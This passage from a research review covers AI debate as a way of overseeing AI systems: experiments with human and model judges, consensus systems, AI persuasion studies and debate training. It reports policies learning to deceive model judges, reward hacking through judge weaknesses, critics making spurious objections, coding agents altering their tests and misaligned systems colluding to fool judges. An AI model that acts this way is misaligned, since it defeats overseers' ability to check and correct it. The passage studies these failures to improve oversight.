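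Again, debate mainly helped judges keep right answers. At every level of initial confidence, they abandoned fewer right answers after debate than after consultancy, while the rates at which they corrected wrong ones did not differ significantly. Consultants often misled judges, who gave up a right answer in about half of the sessions where a consultant argued against it. But judges gave up a wrong answer in three-quarters of the sessions where a consultant argued against it, so right answers had some advantage even without a second debater. This advantage was not apparent in the technology experiment.

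Rahman and colleagues looked for belief bias by comparing mainstream and sceptical judges' chances of being right, after adjusting for factors such as familiarity with AI. Mainstream judges' odds of a right verdict were 0.70 times those of sceptics in consultancy and 1.10 times in debate. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1 or from the other, though Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise the two groups' chances.

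This was also a weak test of the bias, because the groups were almost equally accurate to begin with. Many of the claims have little to do with what the groups disagree about. Someone can think the virus was man-made and still judge fairly whether droplets from talking stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. In the technology experiment, people's general beliefs made a much larger difference to their first answers, but the subjects matter less to them.

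Neither experiment separates belief bias from the sensible use of what people already know. A person with good reasons for a belief should need a stronger argument to give it up. To isolate the bias, researchers could write equally strong arguments for conclusions a person accepts and conclusions they reject, then check whether the person rates the arguments differently.

Debate may also have had an unfair advantage over consultancy in Rahman and colleagues' study. All 68 judges did the consultancy tasks first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had therefore practised and were probably more careful than the full group. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for each condition.

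The study also included claims about climate change, but only AI models judged them. Of these claims, 146 were true and 37 were false, so a judge that called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time. These results add little to what is known about human judges.

### Replacing people with a judge model

If debate helps human judges, developers will want a cheaper judge that does the same job. AI models seem to be better judges than people on the technology questions. The five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate and 79% to 96% afterwards, while people were right 57.6% of the time after the debate.

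But the models had probably learned the facts in training, so Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or false general belief about each technology. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after reading the debates, whereas people with false beliefs had risen from 20.0% to 44.4%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with false beliefs, and GPT-4o improved from 53.8% to 60.9% across both sets of beliefs.

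A model instructed to hold a belief is a poor substitute for one that actually holds it. The models were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its answer may have been following the first half of the instruction. Still, high accuracy on questions whose answers a model already knows is little evidence of how well it weighs arguments, which is the ability a judge needs.

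A judge model can match people's accuracy without reproducing their judgments. After debates on the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%. But when Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the claims that people had judged, the two agreed only 67.9% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 58% of the time, so the model captured some of what led people to their verdicts. It would still have given a different reward in almost a third of cases, which means Ĵ was far from J even though both were about equally far from V.

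Making the judge more like a particular person didn't close that gap. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. Its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with people after debates fell slightly to 66.1%. A developer might prefer the more accurate model for questions of fact, but agreement with the participants matters more for questions about what they want.

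### Predicting what a group will endorse

Debate experiments seldom use questions about values. Carro and colleagues explain that a debate might change people's minds on a subjective question without improving their judgment, and that researchers can't use accuracy to tell the difference when the question has no right answer. The one exception they mention is their own earlier study, which measured how persuasive the debaters were.

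Tessler and colleagues took another approach to such questions in a 2024 paper in *Science*. Their system, the Habermas Machine (named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas), helps people who disagree find a statement they can share. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system chooses one likely to win broad agreement. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

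According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiment took place in April and May 2023 with a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to competing ones by human mediators. It adds that the system took account of dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority.

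This is reward learning with a separate Ĵ for each person and each person's opinion included in the context. The system has no estimate of V. It succeeds when people endorse the statement, which is different from believing it after reflection. Suppose the traveller is planning a trip with two relatives. One of the three wants Bali, another wants Alaska, and the third only wants to see the aunt. All three might endorse "We should choose a trip that everyone can afford and that leaves time for family" without changing their minds about where to go.

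*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) similarly describes the system as looking for "common ground", meaning claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they hold them as deep personal beliefs. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system looks for agreement among participants who are already informed, and that telling them the facts would require a separate system. If none of the three relatives thought of the passport, the system's statement would leave it out.

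Some critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people are supposed to reason for themselves. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that the choices of target, training data and method of combining opinions each reflect a view about what deliberation is for. These objections would apply even if the predictions were perfect.

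Later work has mostly asked where such systems could be used and whether people would accept them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a German survey of 1,850 people, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, though the survey didn't show them any output from such a system. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for participants, to reduce the time they still spend reading and writing. A representative has to predict what the person it represents would say at every step, so prediction errors could affect the whole discussion and not only the choice of a final statement.

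### Persuasion without an opponent

People can also endorse a view because someone argued for it skilfully, and AI systems have become very good at arguing skilfully. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

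The AI systems changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had prepared for about eight hours. Even after coaching from the AI system that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters were still less persuasive than AI. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI systems also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, when each person could donate up to £1.

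The advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to the length and speed of the debaters' own messages. This cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, and the limits changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, but all of these results count against a method that relies on people to notice false claims.

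These conversations resemble consultancy because one side argues without an opponent. They are most relevant to reward learning from ratings of a single output, where a policy could earn approval by adding more claims, true or false. In a debate, an opponent facing 37 claims might not have room to challenge the false ones, which is another reason to limit how much each debater can write. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't include an opponent, so their results don't show how much an opponent would reduce the persuasive effect.

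### Telling judgment from persuasion

For a policy or a holiday, researchers need measurements other than accuracy, and existing studies have made some of them.

One test is to argue each side to similar groups of people. If equally capable advocates can lead people to either conclusion, their verdict mostly depends on which advocate they heard. The consultancy condition in the technology experiment tested this on questions of fact, as did the experiment that gave the better rhetoric to different sides of the detective stories. Hackenburg and colleagues had their persuaders argue for one set position on each issue, so the results don't show whether an AI system could have shifted the same people's views as far in the opposite direction.

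A considered judgment should also survive further argument. In the technology experiment, about 10% of people changed their answer when they discussed it with others after the debate, and they moved towards the truth about as often as away from it. The group's verdicts were therefore fairly stable, but the discussion was a mild test because it lasted only a few minutes.

To test whether people understood the arguments in a debate well enough to apply them elsewhere, Carro and colleagues asked 89 people a different question about the same technology after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. The increase was not significant, so it remains unclear whether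 people had learned something general.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up on whether attitude changes last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again. The effect of the AI systems had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The debate experiments by Carro and Rahman and their colleagues recorded people's final answers in the same session, so measuring whether the effects of debate last would require new data.

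People forget good reasons and can hold false beliefs for a long time, so how long a change of view lasts doesn't prove whether it was considered or the result of mere persuasion. Reminding people of the arguments before asking again would show whether they had forgotten them or no longer found them convincing.

The test closest to the definition of considered judgment would be to tell people what had influenced them and ask whether they stood by their conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims with an automated system, so they could have told people which claims were false, but their follow-up only measured attitudes and donations again. In the traveller's case, the test would be to ask whether they still preferred Bali after learning that a debater had called Alaska a place for dull people only because that remark tended to win debates.

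## Training against a model judge

Laboratories often use a language model as the judge and train on its verdicts (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), because people can't judge every output during training. A model judge can be as accurate as people and still reach different verdicts, so replacing people with a model changes what the policy learns.

### What a model judge replaces

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether other programmers will find the code easy to maintain. In a post about their debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues call this kind of work "fuzzy" and argue that nearly every task is at least partly fuzzy. Human judges also face the problem of length, because one attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. A person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Kenton and colleagues expect developers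 to use each generation of models to judge the next, so the judge will often be weaker than the system it judges.

In the 2018 debate proposal, the model judge learns to predict people's verdicts. Many current judges are instead general-purpose language models that follow written instructions, and their verdicts don't predict any particular person's. According to Kenton and colleagues, people still design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

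Suppose a company tells a judge model to prefer trips that the traveller can afford, can actually take and would enjoy. If the judge picks Bali, its verdict stands in for the one that the people who wrote the rule would reach by applying it themselves. The judge might misapply the rule by overlooking the traveller's passport. The rule might also be incomplete. If it leaves out promises, a judge that follows it perfectly will ignore the aunt in Alaska. Auditors who read a sample of verdicts could catch either mistake, but they could also miss it, and Wen and colleagues found that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people too.

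Giving the judge better rules may not be enough to produce good policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues noticed in early trials that policies wrote outputs designed to win undeserved scores, so they added a rule against this to the judge's instructions. Their trained policies still learned to deceive the judge. They also gave detailed scoring criteria to the smaller judges that scored outputs without reasoning first, but training against these judges still didn't produce good policies.

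Testing a judge before training can also be misleading. On a fixed set of outputs, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold standard only slightly more than the others, yet the two kinds had very different effects in training. A fixed test set can't include the outputs that a policy will discover later.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

If a judge is weaker than the policy, a critic might help it label answers correctly. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested this on programming and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, and added mathematics a month later in *When does debate help a weak judge?* One model answers a problem, and a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. The two copies then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model from the same family decides whether the answer is right. Because the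 critic may agree, it never has to argue for something it thinks is false.

For comparison, the judge also labelled answers after consultancy, in which the first model defends its answer without a critic. It also labelled them after seeing only the answer, as in ordinary training with AI feedback. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. If 60.8% of the answers were right, a judge that accepted everything would be 60.8% accurate but score only 0.378.

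| Task | Debater, judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
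| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as improvements over consultancy. The last column is more relevant to a developer who already uses a model judge, and it is less favourable. In the mathematics row for gpt-oss, debate only made up for the harm consultancy had done. In the last row, the judge did better when it saw only the answer.

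In the original code and logic experiments, debate helped three of the five pairs. For these pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives two conditions for a critic to help, one of which is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help much. Every model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this difference alone doesn't predict whether debate will help.

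The judge must also check what the critic claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and counted how often it had worked through the problem on its own. In the pairs that benefited, judges did this in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge did it in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. After a critic had argued, these two judges often just summarised the arguments.

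Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which of them matters more. The June results also cast doubt on how much the judges actually checked. For the larger Qwen judge, recall (the share of relevant cases that a judge identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop may arise because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion, despite being instructed to check it. If so, the reward is only as reliable as the critic, which is a problem once training rewards the critic for winning.

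Julian Michael, who worked on the earlier hidden-text debates, first objected that macro-F1 favours judges that give a balanced mix of verdicts, while consultancy makes judges agree too often. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random guessing at the judges' actual rates of agreement would produce a difference of about 1 point between debate and consultancy. The observed difference was 14 points, and ordinary accuracy rose by 7.6. Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an aid to grading than an opponent. That seems right, so we can infer little from these results about a critic who gains from every rejection.

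### Training the debaters

Elasky and colleagues didn't train their debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had already trained a much smaller model to debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). It debated copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read, and training favoured the speeches that won. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments, so it predicted people's judgments. Without that training, GPT-4 Turbo had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though consultants argued for the right answer only half the time.

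Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants in the same way produced no clear improvement. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants became repetitive. Debaters' success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what appealed to one particular judge.

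Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the debaters' rebuttals mattered. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments by two consultants who had never seen each other's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing evidence for both answers. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

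### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that in August 2026. They trained one language model to play two roles, Alice and Bob, on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. Each round had four steps:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and criticises it, within a word limit.
3. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the criticism, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
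4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Alice and Bob could both reason in private before writing. The judge stayed frozen throughout training, like the MNIST judge in 2018. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

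Averaging eight votes makes the reward less random. If the judge accepts a solution 60% of the time, a single vote (1 or 0) has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of 0.17. Averaging does not remove a mistake that the judge makes every time, because all eight votes contain it.

Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. They also trained a model without Bob, so that Alice had only to convince the judge, and another with the correct answers as the reward. The last of these shows roughly how well a policy could do with a perfect judge. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with the correct answers. To one more decimal place, the share of the gap that debate recovered was

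(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain is only about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure is even less certain because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If the 77.3% were instead 75.85%, the lower bound of its estimated range, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap.

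The difference was larger after the peak. As training continued, accuracy fell without Bob but stayed close to its peak with Bob. On a fuzzy task, developers have no correct answers to check against, so they can't tell when to stop training. A method that holds its accuracy is therefore more useful than one that reaches the same level only briefly.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. It fell steadily in the runs without Bob and remained stable for much longer in the runs with Bob. The judge was the same model throughout, so only the material it judged had changed. In the runs without Bob, Alice learned ways to win approval that had nothing to do with mathematics. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500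 and became more superficial.

These tricks also worked on new problems. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on held-out problems was smaller when a model judge assigned the reward than when it was based on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be exploitable on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. A few exploitable problems in the training data could therefore do damage well beyond those problems.

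Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching versions of Alice against versions of Bob from nearby stages of training. Both players improved early on, then mostly levelled off about 40% of the way through training, with no clear cycles.

### Which rules held up

The experiment also tested some of the rules people would write for such a system. In one version, Bob's instructions were to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. In another, they were to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both, because both rewarded him for getting Alice's answer rejected.

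Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction too, and Alice's accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that has learned to mislead people may be harder to change than one that has only been told to.

Word limits had a more lasting effect. Bob dominated the early runs, which had no limit, and accuracy collapsed. He has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before choosing his criticism, while she has to write a solution that will survive any criticism he chooses. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced a player's reward for going over. All three limits worked, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. A critic of the Bali plan could point out the passport problem in one sentence, but might not have room to show how a dozen small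 charges make the trip unaffordable.

Letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than the standard one. Bob's criticism slowed the decline in accuracy, and Alice's reply slowed it further. With both, accuracy almost matched that of the standard judge with criticism alone. The standard judge gained nothing from Alice's reply, and in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, further arguments hardly changed any verdicts. Replies may therefore matter mainly when the judge is too weak to check the work and the debaters are being trained against it.

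Another idea was to show the judge two solutions and ask which was better, as in ordinary reward modelling. Policies learned to exploit these comparisons faster than they exploited verdicts on single solutions, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, but its result is harder to interpret. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to make spurious objections and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Carro and colleagues still consider preventing this kind of exploitation an open challenge.

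A policy can improve under a judge whose absolute scores are badly wrong, as long as right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones. This is because reinforcement learning depends on which attempts score higher than others. If a harsh critic lowers every solution's reward by 0.4, the order of the solutions and the direction of training stay the same.

Take two invented judges, each of which reads the same 100 answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

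| | Harsh judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 16 of 80 (20%) | 79 of 80 (99%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1 of 20 (5%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 35% | 80% |
| Extra average reward for a right answer | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with truth | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The lenient judge gives more accurate verdicts, but a policy trained against it earns almost no extra reward for a correct answer. The harsh judge is wrong about most answers, yet it gives about four times as much extra reward for a correct one. It could therefore be better for training, even though it is unreliable for checking whether a particular answer is right.

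As in the 2018 proposal, Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer after training. Even if Bob lies, they would regard the method as working if the pressure of debate made Alice's answers more correct. His false objections would matter much more if a developer kept running the debate after training to check answers.

The harsh judge in the table accepts only 5% of wrong answers on average, but it might accept one unusual type of wrong answer 90% of the time. A policy that discovered this type would get far more reward from it than from correct answers. The reward stays useful only if correct answers score higher than any wrong answers the policy can find. A good critic helps by exposing wrong answers that the judge would otherwise accept.

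The size of the differences between a judge's scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can learn more slowly from a highly accurate reward model than from a much less accurate one. Accuracy here measures only whether the model puts outputs in the right order. A judge that gives every right answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50 ranks them perfectly, but the policy gains very little by improving. Some training algorithms rescale the scores within each group of attempts, which amplifies small differences but also random noise. If a critic were so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the scores would not differ and the policy would have nothing to learn from. More accurate reward models are still usually harder to exploit.

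Theory also gives a reason to take wrong verdicts seriously. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that answers a series of questions and sees only the verdict on each debate, never the right answer. The paper proves that on some problems the best learner makes d mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but every learner makes at least d × k mistakes, up to a constant factor, if the judge errs k times. If d is 10 and the judge errs on 10 of 1,000 questions, the learner could make on the order of 100 mistakes, so a judge that errs 1% of the time would produce a learner that errs roughly 10% of the time. When a learner sees the right answers and a few of them are corrupted, its error rate can instead approach the rate of corruption.

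This is a worst case, in which the errors can fall wherever they do the most harm. The rejections in Wells and colleagues' experiment were probably less damaging because they mostly pushed rewards in the same direction. The two results are compatible, and together suggest that the number of wrong verdicts matters less than whether the errors favour particular wrong answers.

Lechner and colleagues also question how far the 2018 theory applies to training. It shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but the debaters first have to learn that strategy from the judge's verdicts. In some of the problems Lechner and colleagues construct, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes.

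### Does the critic need training?

Debate requires fewer resources if developers can prompt the critic rather than train it. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this in 2026 using best-of-n sampling in place of training. For each problem, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, and had a judge score the resulting debates.

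Suppose one solution scores 0.9 by itself but 0.3 after its most damaging criticism, while another scores 0.7 and then 0.6. A system that selects solutions by the judge's unaided score would choose the first. If the critic also selects the most damaging criticism of each solution, the system would choose the second, because it scores higher after criticism. Arcadia Alignment could increase the selection pressure on solutions and criticisms separately by varying how many of each it selects from.

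On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's unaided score made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. But selecting the most damaging criticism worked no better than using an ordinary one, within the margin of error. Replies improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice, because in their preliminary runs fixed critics did no better than having no critic. This may be because reinforcement learning gives Alice time to find a fixed critic's weaknesses and exploit them on every problem, whereas best-of-n sampling only selects from what an untrained model already writes. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from 28 questions, with debaters that could not reason privately and a judge that answered in a single token. Arcadia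 accepts that these results don't settle whether optimising a critic helps, and that the benefit might appear only on harder questions or under stronger optimisation pressure.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

In Google DeepMind's main experiment, Bob's reward stopped rising fairly early. Bob may have been unable to recognise wrong solutions, or may have recognised them but failed to persuade the judge. To distinguish between these explanations, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers, which they had not used in the main debate training.

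In one version, Bob only had to say whether Alice's final answer was right, and earned reward when he was correct. He learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other version, he earned reward when the judge reached the right verdict, so he had to defend Alice's correct answers as well as expose her wrong ones. He improved at this, but slowly. The two rewards measure different things, so their sizes aren't comparable, but the first version shows that the model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

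Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge may have been too reluctant to change its first opinion. Either problem would limit debate even with an honest critic. A critic might know that the passport will arrive in time and still be unable to find an argument that this judge accepts. In ordinary debate, Bob also has easier ways to earn reward, since an unfair attack that persuades the judge earns as much as a sound one.

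This adds to the conditions from Elasky and colleagues. Comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's shows whether the critic has any knowledge to pass on. Developers would also need to measure how much of that knowledge affects the verdict, and whether the critic can sway the judge just as easily when the critic is wrong.

### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, in mathematics, code, logic or reading comprehension, so researchers could tell when the reward and the quality of the work had begun to diverge. Nobody has a list of correct answers for questions such as whether the traveller should break the promise to the aunt, so researchers can't calculate the judge's correlation with truth or find the point at which accuracy peaks. Kenton and colleagues expect that a model judge may also be much worse at telling sound reasoning from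 flattering or merely plausible arguments on such questions.

Even in mathematics, the judge rules only on the final answer, so Bob can expose a real mistake in Alice's reasoning that doesn't change the answer. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the advantage of checking a single disputed step. With values, a judge would have to decide whether a weak argument for keeping a promise means that the traveller should break it.

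For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the correct answers. This would be practical, but Liu, Yu and colleagues used a stronger model in the same role, and the policies they trained learned to deceive it. Higher scores from the stronger model could therefore mean that the policy had improved or that it had found a weakness the stronger model shares with the judge used in training. People could read a sample of the outputs to find out which, but on questions of value they might disagree with one another as well as with the model.

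Kenton and colleagues are more concerned with using debate to keep mistakes in the reward from teaching a system bad habits than with using it to teach values. A coding agent that earns reward by altering its tests, for example, might become more likely to ignore what users want elsewhere. A critic that reports the altered tests could prevent this without settling any deep question about what people value, because the judge only has to recognise that the agent did not do what the user asked. This works only if the critic competes to win. Two systems that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so Kenton and colleagues propose starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned.
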